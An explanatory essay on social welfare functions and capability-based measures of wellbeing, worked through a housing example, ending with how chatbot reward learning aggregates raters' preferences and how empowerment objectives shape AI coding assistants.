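The way a planner can compare people's welfare nearly determines the rule for combining it. Under Arrow's conditions, as the first section explained, comparing only gains leads to adding up welfare, though according to Roberts each person's welfare must have equal weight only if the rule is to treat everyone alike. A planner who can compare only levels of welfare must judge each outcome by how well off a single person is in it. If the rule must also treat people alike and give the worse-off at least as much weight as the better-off, that person must be the worst-off. A planner could therefore adopt utilitarianism, or the philosopher John Rawls's priority for the least advantaged, because of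 a view about measurement rather than justice.

A planner who can compare both levels and gains still has limited information about inequality. Roberts gives the example of a planner who thinks that utilities of 8 and 14 for two people are as good as 10 each. Changing the unit and zero point in the same way for both people can turn 8 and 14 into 9 and 12, or into 6 and 18, with the alternative still at 10 each. A planner who accepts 9 and 12 as equally good must therefore accept 6 and 18 too, despite the wider gap. The planner also can't distinguish a society in abject poverty from one with unlimited riches, because adding the same amount to everyone's score changes no comparison of levels or gains.

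Prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, needs a utility scale with a meaningful zero. A prioritarian planner applies a concave function, one whose curve flattens as it rises, to each person's utility and then adds up the results. A common choice of function is u^r, where u is the person's utility and r is between 0 and 1. A smaller r gives greater priority to the badly off.

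A planner who sets r = 1/2 adds square roots and gets 6.69 for Repair and 6.73 for Move, so she chooses Move. A planner who sets r = 1/4 gets 4.47 for Repair and 4.46 for Move, so he chooses Repair. The two planners agree about every resident's welfare and that the worse-off deserve priority, but disagree about how much priority. The ranking also depends on where the welfare scale puts zero. If the second planner adds 10 to every score, which preserves every comparison of levels and gains, he gets 5.90 for Repair and 5.92 for Move, so he chooses Move.

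### Harsanyi's argument from risk

John Harsanyi reached the weighted sum by a different route in 1955, starting from how people and planners should handle risk. His aggregation theorem has three premises:

1. Each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
2. So does the planner's ranking of lotteries.
3. If every person is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the planner.

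The planner therefore maximises the expected value of W = a × u(Ana) + b × u(Ben) + c × u(Cai) + d, where a, b and c are fixed weights and d is a constant. The weights can all be positive if the planner also favours any lottery that someone prefers and nobody opposes.

The proof uses mixtures of lotteries. Every lottery gives each of the three residents an expected utility, so the planner can summarise it as a list of three numbers. By the third premise, two lotteries with the same list are equally good, so a lottery's score depends only on its list. Repair has the list 4, 6, 5 and Move has 9, 3, 4. A coin toss between them has the list 6.5, 4.5, 4.5, which is halfway between the two. Since the planner maximises expected utility, the toss's score must also be halfway between the scores of Repair and Move. The same proportionality holds for mixtures of any lotteries at any odds, and the only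 rules for turning lists into scores that preserve it are weighted sums plus a constant.

The worst-off rule is inconsistent with maximising expected utility. If the planner applies the rule to each person's expected utility, a coin toss between Repair and Move scores 4.5, while Repair scores 4 and Move scores 3. The planner would then prefer the coin toss to either option, which an expected-utility maximiser can never do.

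The theorem doesn't determine the weights. If the planner triples Ben's scores and divides Ben's weight by three, the weighted total stays the same, so the planner still needs interpersonal comparisons to say which weights treat the residents equally. The theorem also doesn't resolve Sen and Weymark's doubt about whether the utilities measure welfare. The third premise is much less plausible when people have different beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two men who both want to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning, which makes their agreement poor evidence that the duel is a good idea.

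Harsanyi's second argument was a thought experiment, which Manski contrasts with Rawls's. People choose a rule for society without knowing who they will be in it. Harsanyi thought they would assume an equal chance of being anyone and maximise their expected utility. In the housing case, they would choose Move, which has an average utility of 5.33, over Repair, which has an average of 5. Rawls thought they would instead make the worst position as good as possible, although his version concerned basic goods such as income and liberties, not utility. Arrow doubted that people with very different lives could know enough about each other to agree on either rule.

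The economist Peter Diamond made the best-known objection to the aggregation theorem in 1967. Suppose a dry flat becomes vacant, and Ana and another tenant, Dee, need it equally. Whoever gets it has utility 1 and the other has 0. The sum is 1 whether the council gives the flat to Ana, gives it to Dee or tosses a coin. A planner who satisfies the second premise, and is indifferent between the two tenants, must therefore be indifferent between giving Ana the flat and tossing for it. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives Dee a fair chance. If he is right, the planner's ranking should violate the independence axiom.

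Public practice partly supports Diamond's view. Manski lists American policies that give people equal chances but not equal outcomes, including jury service, random tax audits and the Vietnam draft lottery. He also notes that equal chances are usually not enough in a democracy. People with the same income and deductions pay the same tax, and nobody would accept a lottery over tax rates instead.

Defenders of the theorem reply that Diamond describes the outcomes incompletely. "Dee has no flat after losing a fair toss" and "Dee has no flat because the council picked Ana" are different outcomes, and Dee may be worse off in the second. If being passed over lowers Dee's welfare by 0.1, giving the flat to Ana scores 0.9 and the toss scores 1, so the toss has the higher sum and no axiom is violated. This works if unfairness harms the person who suffers it, but no sum of the tenants' welfare can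 include unfairness that is bad without making Dee's life go worse. The reply also needs a limit on how outcomes may be redescribed, because without one a planner can make almost any pattern of choices fit the axioms.

Diamond's planner also has a problem once Ana wins the coin toss. The planner must again choose whether to give her the flat or toss for it, and the original reasoning seems to support another toss. To stop, the planner has to take into account that Dee has already had a chance. That is sensible, but it treats the history of the decision as part of the outcome, much as the defenders propose.

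### Whether anyone can make the comparisons

Every rule in Sen's table depends on comparing people's welfare. In the 1930s the economist Lionel Robbins persuaded much of the profession that such comparisons had no scientific basis. "Every mind is inscrutable to every other mind," he wrote in 1938. If Ana says the damp is unbearable and Ben says the same of the commute, then in Robbins's view no observation could settle which of them suffers more.

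In the same year, Robbins described his own approach to politics as "provisional utilitarianism", which counts each person as one and asks what brings the greatest happiness (quoted in Atkinson, *Economics as a Moral Science*). He argued that counting people equally is an ethical assumption rather than a finding, but he did not conclude that governments should ignore the question. Many economists drew a stronger lesson and restricted themselves to the Pareto principle.

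Sen answers that comparisons don't have to be exact to be useful. We can be confident that the Emperor Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost, even if we can't match up their utilities one by one. Similarly, in the housing case, if a unit on Ben's scale is worth k units on Ana's, and Cai's units match Ana's, then Move is better when 5 − 3k − 1 is above zero, which means k is below 4/3. A planner who is sure only that k lies between 0.5 and 1.2 can still choose Move. If k could be anywhere between 1 and 3, the planner can't tell from the sum whether Move is better.

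Sen also cites the philosopher Donald Davidson, who argued that we could hardly understand other people's minds without comparing them with our own. Davidson's argument makes total scepticism about such comparisons hard to sustain, because the sceptic would have to doubt everyday judgements about who is in pain. But it supports only rough comparisons, and the residents' sums differ by one point.

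Some economists avoid comparing feelings by scoring each person's worst option 0 and their best option 1. If Repair and Move are the only options, adding these scores amounts to a majority vote, which Repair wins by 2 to 1. If leaving the estate as it is becomes a third option, with utilities of 3 for Ana and 0 for Ben and Cai, the rescaled totals are 2.17 for Repair and 2.3 for Move. Move now wins, even though all three people rank the added option last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also raises a moral objection. The method treats someone who is content with cheap food as no better off than someone whom only caviar will satisfy, once each has what they want, and it is not obvious that this is fair to the person with modest tastes.

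A planner can also compare something easier to observe than feelings, such as income, health or what people are able to do. That makes the comparison much easier to check, but the planner then has to defend the choice of what to compare.

### Who picks the welfare function

Economists often make these choices themselves and say little about them. Atkinson looked at the 46 regular articles in the 2006 volume of the *Economic Journal*. Several of the first fifteen drew conclusions about welfare or optimal policy, but none of the 46 examined the criteria behind such conclusions. Some economists avoid the issue by modelling a country as a set of identical households, so that nobody's interests conflict. Others add up everyone's gains, measured in money, which Robert Lucas described in 2003 as the general logic of quantitative welfare analysis.

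Manski calls the welfare functions that economists usually produce "pragmatic". Economists base them partly on guesses about what society values, partly on evidence about preferences and partly on what makes the mathematics manageable. Manski has used such functions himself, but worries that they are often remote from what people want. In the June 2025 version of his paper, he also accuses some economists of picking a function to suit a policy. The introduction to the October revision drops this accusation and keeps only the worry about realism.

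Manski's examples show how much can depend on the choice. In research on income tax, economists apply a concave function to people's utilities to reflect concern about inequality. The degree of concavity affects how much redistribution they recommend, and Manski observes that researchers have picked it without studying how much the public cares about equality. Climate economists must choose a discount rate, which sets how much future costs and benefits count today. In 2007 Nicholas Stern used a low rate and concluded that governments should cut emissions fast, while William Nordhaus used a high one and concluded that they should act slowly.

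In these cases, researchers chose the function, and their choice mattered. This doesn't prove that anyone chose in bad faith. A convenient function can be a reasonable first approximation if the researcher also reports the results under other functions.

Manski would like economists to find out what people want, including what they want for others. Ana's utility function can include how evenly the council shares out its help, if she cares about that. The council could also ask residents which rule to use. But if Ana wants the sum and Cai wants the worst-off rule, the council needs a further rule to combine their preferences, and Manski accepts that someone outside the process has to supply it.

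### Welfare functions in machine learning

Developers of machine-learning systems make the same choices, often without noticing. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, start from the most common training goal, making as many correct predictions as possible. This goal averages over people, so it is already a social welfare function. It assumes that everyone benefits equally from a correct prediction and that everyone counts the same.

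One proposal would make welfare a core criterion for designing and judging learning systems used on people, alongside existing criteria such as how well a system performs on new data. Its objective is the average of w(x) × u(x), where u(x) is the benefit to person x and w(x) is a weight that a planner chooses. In one example, a school trains a model to predict which pupils will pass an exam if they get extra help. Selecting the pupils most likely to pass maximises the number of passes, but it ignores how much each pupil would gain from passing, and some of those selected may not turn up.

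Including benefits in the objective creates a new difficulty, because people know their own benefits better than the system does. If the system gives more accurate predictions to those who say they need them most, everyone has a reason to exaggerate. Rosenfeld and Xu want designers to borrow tools from economics, such as auctions and contracts, that give people reasons to be truthful. They acknowledge the standard complaints about welfare economics, including the need to compare utility across people. Their formula still requires that comparison, since someone has to put u(x) on a common scale and choose w(x), but it makes these choices visible and open to argument.

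They are much harder to see when a developer trains a chatbot by fitting a single reward function to many raters' comparisons of answers. The usual model assumes that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's reward minus B's. This is the Boltzmann model of the previous section with β = 1, applied as if all the comparisons came from one slightly inconsistent person.

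When the raters really disagree, the fitting procedure acts as a voting rule. The best-fitting rewards make each answer's predicted number of wins match its actual number. If every pair comes up equally often, an answer with a higher reward has more predicted wins, so the rewards rank the answers by how often they won, which is the Borda count ranking. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell drew attention to this in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023).

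Suppose 100 raters judge three answers to a medical question. Sixty prefer the blunt answer to the gentle one and the gentle one to the evasive one. The other forty prefer gentle to evasive and evasive to blunt. If every rater judges every pair, the wins are:

| | Against blunt | Against gentle | Against evasive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | – | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Gentle | 40 | – | 100 | 140 |
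| Evasive | 40 | 0 | – | 40 |

The gentle answer gets the highest reward, although 60% of the raters prefer the blunt one. If the developer had left the evasive answer out of the data, the blunt answer would have won by 60 to 40. So the chatbot's manner can depend on which bad answers the developer included, which violates Arrow's independence condition. The comparisons also don't show whether the 40% who prefer the gentle answer find the blunt one slightly cold or deeply distressing, because each comparison records only which answer won.

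Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed estimating a spread of possible rewards for each answer, so that developers can see where raters disagree. Later work has tested reward learning against the conditions of social choice theory. Ge and colleagues showed in 2024 that if the reward must be a linear function of an answer's features, the standard method can rank one answer above another when every rater prefers the second, which violates even the Pareto principle. Rosenfeld and Xu report that some researchers now train for several objectives at once, but that most work on alignment still uses a single reward.

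## Measuring welfare by what people are able to do and be

Two tenants with the same income and identical flats can lead very different lives because they differ in what they can do with what they have. Sen proposed measuring welfare by what people can do and be, rather than by their goods or satisfaction, and set out a formal model in his 1985 book *Commodities and Capabilities*.

### From goods to capability sets

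The model starts with a bundle of goods, x, which might include a bicycle and a week's food. These goods have characteristics, c(x), which are the same for every owner. The bicycle offers transport and the food contains calories. A utilisation function, f, describes how a particular person turns the characteristics into functionings:

b = f(c(x))

Here b is a list of the person's achievements, such as how well nourished and how mobile they are. If X is the set of bundles of goods the person can obtain, and F is the set of ways they can use them, then their capability set Q contains every b that some x in X and some f in F would produce. Q contains whole combinations of achievements because two achievements can be possible separately but not together. A parent may be free to take a full-time job or to look after a small child all day, but not to do both.

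An income measure captures differences in the goods people can obtain (X) but misses differences in what they can do with those goods (F). *Functionings and Capabilities* (Basu and López-Calva, 2002) gives the example of two people who own the same bicycle, one of whom has a disability and can't ride as far. Sen describes two poor people, one of whom has more money and eats more but is more undernourished, because of a faster metabolism and a parasitic disease. Sen thinks it obvious that this person has the lower standard of living.

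Researchers call the conditions that shape F "conversion factors". They can be personal, like metabolism, environmental, like climate, or social, like customs of dress. Sen argues that the same capability, such as appearing in public without shame, costs more in a richer society. Adam Smith observed in 1776 that a day-labourer in most of Europe would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt, although the Greeks and Romans had lived comfortably without linen. A poverty line can therefore be fixed in terms of capabilities and still rise in terms of income. Sen's argument is a reply to Rhodes Boyson, a British minister who in 1984 mocked the idea of relative poverty by pointing out that Americans on the poverty line earned over fifty times the average Indian income.

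Disability shows the problem with measuring welfare by income most clearly. Suppose Eva and Finn each have £120 a week after rent. Eva takes the bus into town for £5 return. Finn uses a wheelchair, the buses have no ramps, and an accessible taxi costs £20 return. After four trips Eva has £100 left and Finn has £40. Eva's capability set includes eight trips with £80 left, but Finn couldn't afford eight trips even by spending the whole £120 on taxis. An extra £60 a week would let Finn match Eva's four trips and £100. Ramps on the buses would do the same without extra income. No amount of income would get Finn up the stairs to a friend's flat in a building without a lift.

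In *Equality of What?*, Sen (1979) argued that the usual rules overlook claims like Finn's. Suppose a planner has £100 to divide, and Finn gets half as much utility as Eva from any given sum. If Eva's utility is the square root of her money, a planner who maximises total utility gives Eva £80 and Finn £20, so Finn gets less money on top of his existing disadvantage. A planner who maximises the utility of the worst-off person gives Finn £80 and Eva £20, which leaves each with a utility of about 4.5.

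Now suppose that Finn has a sunny temperament, which adds 3.5 to Finn's utility at any income. With £50 each, Finn and Eva are about equally happy, so the worst-off rule no longer gives Finn anything extra. Rawls's theory doesn't either, because it compares people by their basic goods, and Finn has the same goods as Eva. If Finn still has a claim to help, it must rest on something other than utility or goods, and Sen bases it on the fact that Finn can't get about. The example doesn't show that utilitarians always neglect disabled people, because maximising the sum would favour Finn if an extra pound did more for Finn than for Eva.

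### Ranking sets of options

A planner who wants to maximise capability has to say which of two capability sets is larger or better. Sen uses a valuation function v for a single list of functionings, and he held that only such a function can turn the list into one number, as *Sen on well being* (2011) recounts. The simplest extension to sets gives each set the value of its best member, but then the other options add nothing to the set's value, as the example of fasting showed.

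Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, looked for a ranking that values choice itself. They proposed three axioms:

- Sets with only one option all offer the same freedom, since none offers a choice.
- Two different options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets, or removing it from both, does not change how they compare.

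Suppose the options are flats a, b, c and d. By the first axiom, having only a is as good as having only c. By the third, adding b to both keeps them equally good, so {a, b} is as good as {c, b}. Swapping b for d in the same way shows that {a, b} is as good as {c, d}. The planner can therefore turn any set into any other of the same size, one swap at a time, without gain or loss. The second axiom ranks {a, b} above {a}, and adding the same further options to both sides extends this to larger sets. Ranking sets by their number of options is therefore the only way to satisfy all three axioms.

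Pattanaik and Xu themselves called this principle of counting options naive. Sen objected that it would make three dreadful options offer as much freedom as three excellent ones. Counting also treats a choice between two equally good brands of washing liquid like a choice between two careers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the washing liquid example from the philosopher Bernard Williams. If a capability is anything a person is able to do, a larger set of capabilities may also include more ways to pollute or hurt people.

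Later work tried to repair the result by adding information about the options. *Freedom of choice* (Klemisch-Ahlert 1993) proposed comparing the range that the options span, so that a second, nearly identical flat adds little. This deals with the washing liquid example, but a terrible flat can widen the range as much as an excellent one. In 1998 Pattanaik and Xu suggested counting only options that a reasonable person might prefer to the rest of the set. That excludes the terrible flat, but someone has to decide which preferences are reasonable.

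Another repair, based on the economist David Kreps's 1979 work on flexibility, is to value options by how they might be used later. Suppose Cai has a 90% chance of continuing to prefer the estate, which would then be worth 10, and a 10% chance of falling out with the neighbours, in which case staying would be worth 2 and leaving 8. If Cai can only stay, the expected value is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2. If Cai can also leave, it is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 8 = 9.8, so the option to leave is worth 0.6. This approach explains why people pay to keep options open, but not the fasting person's loss, because an option that someone is certain never to take is still worth nothing.

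Counting options cannot rank most sets when functionings vary continuously, because most sets then contain infinitely many options. Pattanaik and Xu (2000), in *On ranking opportunity sets in economic environments*, found that different plausible axioms lead to different kinds of measure for such sets. Volume is one natural measure, but stretching part of a scale, such as the top half of a health score, can change which of two sets is larger. If health has only an ordinal scale, the stretched scale is equally valid.

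*Beyond Welfarism* (2021) argues that the characteristic features of the capability approach are not enough to achieve three of its aims together: valuing freedom for its own sake, avoiding adaptive preferences (those that have shrunk to fit limited options), and respecting people's diversity without paternalism. If a housing planner uses tenants' own preferences to decide which options matter, a tenant who has given up hope of a better home will leave better homes off the list. If the planner uses somebody else's judgement, tenants with unusual priorities lose out. If the planner doesn't judge the options' value at all, dreadful ones count as much as excellent ones.

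Most empirical studies measure what people achieve, not their capability sets. Fayard, Mazri and Tsoukiàs, in *Capability Theory inspired tools for aiding policy design*, find this unsurprising, because most of the studies are about poverty, and people rarely choose to be undernourished. They think achievements are a less suitable measure in other settings, where a planner would have to predict what people will choose. But data on people's resources, conversion factors and values, which are needed to measure capability, are hard and expensive to collect. A capability set that simply lists options also omits how secure each one is. Robeyns, in *Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice*, gives the example of an equally talented man and woman who can both succeed in a profession, but the woman's chance is lower because of bias.

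Fayard and colleagues propose computing a frontier for each citizen instead of scoring the sets. The frontier consists of the attainable combinations that no other attainable combination beats on the dimensions that matter to that person. When a policy changes people's resources or conversion factors, the planner compares their frontiers before and after to see who gains or loses which options. This method can't rank the old and new frontiers when they cross. It would also miss some losses of choice, because a frontier excludes every option that is worse than another on all counts.

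### Weights and thresholds

Setting the other options aside and looking only at what a person would achieve doesn't remove the need for weights. Suppose the planner scores Cai's housing and company from 0 to 10:

| | Housing | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | 4 | 8 |
| Move | 8 | 5 |

If housing has weight w and company has weight 1 − w, Repair scores 4w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 4w, and Move scores 8w + 5(1 − w) = 5 + 3w. The scores are equal when w = 3/7, or about 0.43. Repair scores higher when w is below this value, and Move scores higher when w is above it.

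Equal weights would favour Move by 6.5 to 6, but they are not neutral. A weight has no meaning until the planner has fixed the scales, so "equal" weights can favour either functioning. If the planner had scored company from 0 to 5 instead, the company scores would be 4 and 2.5, and the choice would flip at a housing weight of 3/11, or about 0.27.

Sen says the weights can come from the person's own values, which he calls self-evaluation, or from values that the society widely shares, which he calls standard-evaluation. If Cai gives housing a weight of 0.3, Repair scores 6.8 and Move scores 5.9. If the usual weight in the city is 0.6, Move scores 6.8 and Repair scores 5.6. Sen sees no contradiction, because the two evaluations are meant for different questions. Shared standards suit a study of how many people are poor, and he cites Joanna Mack and Stewart Lansley's *Poor Britain* (1985), which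 found considerable agreement in surveys about what people need. By that standard, about a seventh of the British population fell below the minimum. But the council has to choose one plan, so it still has to decide whose weights to use.

Sen also denies that planners need exact weights. If everyone accepts that the housing weight lies between 0.5 and 0.7, Move is better throughout that range. If the range is 0.3 to 0.6, it includes 3/7 and the plans stay unranked. Narrowing the range can rank more pairs, but Sen sees nothing embarrassing about leaving some unranked. A planner can still report that Cai would have better housing but less company, which may be more useful than a total.

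The philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed the other main version of the approach, and she does not allow governments to trade its most important elements against each other. She lists ten central capabilities:

1. Life
2. Bodily health, including adequate shelter
3. Bodily integrity
4. Senses, imagination and thought
5. Emotions
6. Practical reason
7. Affiliation, which covers living with and for others
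8. Living with concern for other species
9. Play
10. Control over one's political and material environment

Robeyns explains that these capabilities have the status of rights. A just society must bring each person up to a threshold level of each one, and may not infringe any of them to pursue other social advantages.

Suppose the threshold is 6 for both housing and company, and the scores measure what Cai would be able to achieve. Repair fails on housing and Move fails on company. If the thresholds are constraints, neither plan is permitted and there is nothing to maximise. Choosing the plan with the smaller shortfall, which is 1 under Move and 2 under Repair, would treat a point of housing as worth a point of company, the kind of exchange the thresholds were meant to prevent. Lowering both thresholds to 4 would let both plans pass, but the list would then give no reason to prefer either.

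Nussbaum calls such choices tragic. In her view, a government that can't secure every central capability wrongs someone whatever it does, and should ask how to arrange things so that people don't face the same choice again. For the council, that might mean looking for better flats close together. This is good advice if there is time to find a third plan, but it doesn't help a planner who must choose between Repair and Move today.

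Sen rejects a fixed list. In Robeyns's account of the dispute, Sen thinks that different purposes need different lists and that the people a policy affects should choose which capabilities count. Nussbaum replies that without a definite list the approach offers little guidance on justice. Clark's fieldwork suggests that most people would endorse most of the capabilities that Sen and Nussbaum recommend, but that both leave out many things people have reason to value. That supports starting with a list like Nussbaum's and letting people amend it. Agreement on the entries still wouldn't settle the housing case, since Ana and Cai can both value housing and company but disagree about which matters more.

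### Counting deprivations

Sabina Alkire and James Foster's method, published in 2011, is among the most widely used ways of turning functionings into a number. It uses two kinds of cutoff. One is set for each dimension and determines whether a person is deprived in it. The other is the number of deprivations at which a person counts as poor. In this example 1 marks a deprivation:

| | Dry home | Health care | Income | Company | Total |
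|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Ben | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cai | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Dee | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the poverty cutoff is 2, Ana and Cai are poor. The share of people in poverty, H, is 2/4 = 0.5. The intensity, A, is the average share of deprivations among the poor. Ana has 3 of the 4 deprivations and Cai has 2, so A = (0.75 + 0.5)/2 = 0.625. The poverty measure is H × A = 0.3125. If Cai also lost access to health care, H would stay the same, but A would rise to 0.75 and the measure to 0.375.

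The method works with ordinal data because it uses only whether someone is above or below each cutoff. It therefore does not register how far below they are, so the measure would not change if Ana's flat became twice as damp.

The method was designed to measure poverty, and using it as an objective produces odd results. Suppose the council can remove one deprivation. Removing one of Ana's lowers the measure to 0.25, while removing one of Cai's lowers it to 0.1875, because Cai then stops counting as poor and Cai's remaining deprivation is no longer counted either. Helping Ben doesn't change the measure. A planner who minimises the measure would therefore help Cai, although Ana is deprived in more ways.

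The United Nations has used the method, with unequal weights, in its global Multidimensional Poverty Index since 2010. Martin Ravallion, then the World Bank's director of research, objected to the trade-offs that such weights imply. In the version he criticised, a child's death added as much to a household's score as a dirt floor, cooking with wood and a lack of basic possessions combined. He asked how anyone could defend that equivalence. He preferred to report the dimensions separately unless there was a good basis for combining them.

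Ravallion raised the same complaint about the Human Development Index, which combines a country's life expectancy, schooling and income. Since 2010 the index has been a geometric mean, the cube root of the product of its three scores, and the income score uses the logarithm of income. With life expectancy L and yearly income per head Y in dollars, the formula makes one more year of life expectancy worth about Y × ln(Y/100) / (L − 20) dollars of yearly income. That is roughly $58 in a country with an income of $1,000 and a life expectancy of 60, and $5,200 in a country with an income of $50,000 and a life expectancy of 80. Some difference is to be expected because poorer people have fewer dollars to give up, but the year is also worth less as a share of income in the poor country, about 6% compared with 10% in the rich one. Few readers of the rankings would guess that they contain such a judgement.

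Alkire and Foster's defenders reply that the weights are public, so anyone can dispute them or check whether other weights change the results. They also have a strong argument against reporting each dimension separately, which is that separate figures don't show whether the same people are deprived in several dimensions. Suppose two buildings have four tenants each. In the first, one tenant lacks all four things in the table and the others lack none. In the second, each tenant lacks a different one. The separate figures for the two buildings are identical, but the combined measure is 0.25 for the first and 0 for the second. A planner needs to know about that overlap, but reporting how many people have one, two, three or four deprivations would show it without combining the dimensions into one index.

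### When people have different priorities

Two principles for comparing lives can together produce a contradiction, though many people would readily accept both. The first is that if one person has more of every valuable functioning than another, that person is better off. The second is that if someone, on reflection, ranks one life above another for themselves, the life they rank higher is better for them.

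Suppose Ana cares mostly about housing and Cai cares mostly about company. In each pair below, the housing score comes first:

1. Ana is better off with (8, 4) than with (5, 8), because she prefers it.
2. Ana with (5, 8) is better off than Cai with (4, 7), because she has more of both.
3. Cai is better off with (4, 7) than with (9, 5), because Cai prefers it.
4. Cai with (9, 5) is better off than Ana with (8, 4), because Cai has more of both.

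The chain implies that Ana at (8, 4) is better off than Ana at (8, 4), which is a contradiction. The preferences need not be extreme, since a housing weight of 0.8 for Ana and 0.2 for Cai is enough.

Pattanaik and Xu proved in 2007 that the conflict is general. Given a mild continuity condition, dominance in functionings rules out even a small difference in how people's priorities count. Brun and Tungodden reached a similar conclusion in 2004 about ranking people only where all their valuations agree. Fleurbaey and Trannoy showed in 2003 that the problem also affects redistribution. An egalitarian may want to transfer goods from people who have more of everything to people who have less of everything. Ana has more of everything in the situation in steps 2 and 3, and Cai does in the situation in steps 1 and 4, so the egalitarian would help Cai in the first and Ana in the second. But if Ana's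 housing weight is exactly 4/7 and Cai's is 2/7, each considers themselves equally well off in both situations.

Leaving some comparisons open does not remove the contradiction, because the four steps use only comparisons that one of the principles settles. A planner who keeps dominance and otherwise ranks lives only where everyone's valuations agree can avoid the contradiction, but then can't say that Cai is better off with (4, 7) than with (9, 5), because Ana would disagree. This is a problem for a theory whose proponents object to treating people as if they were all alike.

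Sen's answer is to rely on public reasoning instead of a formula. The residents would discuss which functionings matter and how much, and might change their minds. Baujard and Gilardone (2015) argue in *Sen is not a capability theorist* that readers misunderstand Sen when they think he is replacing utility with capability in the same formula. Adding up capabilities would keep the form of welfarism and change only the quantity being added. On this reading, the impossibility results are objections to a project Sen never had. They still matter to anyone who wants an objective function, because discussion can end with Ana at 0.6 and Cai at 0.3, on opposite sides of 3/7.

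The economist Marc Fleurbaey gives up dominance instead. His measure, equivalent income, is the income that would be as good for a person as their present life if everything else were at a reference level, such as perfect health. Suppose Ana has £20,000 a year and mild asthma, and would pay £5,000 a year to be rid of it. Her equivalent income is £15,000. Dee has £18,000 and worse asthma, but minds it less and would pay only £1,000, so her equivalent income is £17,000. Ana therefore counts as worse off than Dee, although she has more money and better health. The measure reflects each person's own priorities and doesn't require anyone to compare feelings.

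The ranking depends on the reference level. If the planner used Dee's worse asthma instead of perfect health, Dee's equivalent income would be £18,000. Ana might need £26,000 to accept asthma that bad, so she would count as better off than Dee. Fleurbaey has good reason to choose perfect health, because two healthy people with the same income then count as equally well off. A reference level of bad health would rank them by how much they would hate to be ill. Such a reference level is harder to find for how much company people have, since some people like to be alone.

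Adaptive preferences are a problem for equivalent income too. Dee may mind asthma less only because Dee has never breathed easily, and that resignation would raise Dee's equivalent income. Fleurbaey wants to use people's considered preferences instead of their first answers to a survey, which helps if reflection changes Dee's mind. If it doesn't, the planner has to accept the figure or overrule Dee's preferences.

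### Whether capability needs a theory of welfare

Each of these methods assumes that the planner knows which functionings are valuable. Sen acknowledges that the list of people's doings and beings is enormous and possibly infinite, and that choosing among them is a value judgement. The philosopher L. W. Sumner argues that such a judgement requires a theory of welfare, which the capability approach doesn't supply. If being well housed counts as valuable because people value it, the planner is relying on a subjective theory, in which things are good for people because they value them. If it counts whether or not people value it, the planner is relying on an objective list, which faces the usual objection that it treats things as good for people who don't care about them.

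Sumner's own theory is that welfare consists in being happy with one's life, provided that the happiness is informed and autonomous. That condition excludes contentment produced by propaganda, so Sen's example of it does not count against the theory. On Sumner's view, functionings are mostly sources of welfare rather than parts of it. They may still be the right target for a government, because it can improve functionings such as being adequately sheltered more easily than it can make people happy.

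Basu and López-Calva partly defend the capability approach. They see functionings, the things people do and are, as prior to utility, in that people may reach a certain level of utility through them. They think the approach can develop without settling what utility is. They doubt that anyone can fully formalise capability, but point out that the same may be true of liberty and happiness, which are still useful ideas.

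This reply works where the theories of welfare agree. Damp that worsens Ana's asthma is bad for her whether welfare is happiness, satisfied preference or a list of goods, so the planner can count it without choosing a theory. But the theories may disagree about Cai. On Sumner's theory, the weight of company against housing depends on how each would affect Cai's satisfaction with life. On a preference theory it depends on what Cai wants, and on an objective list it may depend on neither. These theories could put the housing weight on different sides of 3/7, so the planner can't use the functionings to choose between Repair and Move without first choosing a theory of welfare.

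## Objectives for AI systems that count human options

Some AI researchers hope to avoid choosing a theory of welfare by building systems that increase what people could achieve. Such a system would need a model of what people can do and what would result, but not a list of valuable functionings or an estimate of anyone's preferences.

### Empowerment as influence

In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined an agent's "empowerment" as the capacity of the channel from its actions to later states of the world. In communication engineering, channel capacity is the most information, in bits, that a sender can get through to a receiver. Here the sender is the agent and the receiver is the later state of the world. If Ana can press any of four buttons and each opens a different door, the open door shows which button she pressed, so her empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits.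 If two of the buttons open the same door, it is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. If a random door opens regardless of which button she presses, it is 0. As Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) explain in *Empowerment*, the measure concerns potential influence, so in the first case Ana has 2 bits even if she never presses a button.

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) proposed assistants that raise a person's empowerment instead of guessing the person's goal, which is hard when there are many possible goals. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) proved that, for a patient enough person, empowerment gives a lower bound on a measure of the reward the person can expect. The proof assumes that every way of spreading rewards over the states of the world is equally likely. This is an assumption about values, and it is unrealistic because most people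 care far more about whether their home is dry than about which way the door opens.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to a language model that suggests code. When a programmer's next lines are easy to predict, typing them gives the programmer little influence over the finished program. The team therefore trained the assistant to write the predictable part and stop where the programmer faces a real choice. They cut existing programs off at random points and kept the longest continuation that a language model rated as likely enough. In a blind comparison, 14 of 18 programmers said they would rather use this assistant than an untrained one limited to 20 tokens (word fragments) per suggestion. The trained assistant made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 for the untrained one, and programmers accepted 8.1% of them, compared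 with 6.2%.

The trained assistant's suggestions were about half as long, so some programmers may have just liked the brevity. But in simulations with a second language model as the programmer, the trained assistant led to more solved problems than untrained assistants whose suggestions were capped at 10 tokens. The training rule uses only a rough upper bound on the influence of the next token, so these results support stopping at decision points more than maximising empowerment in general.

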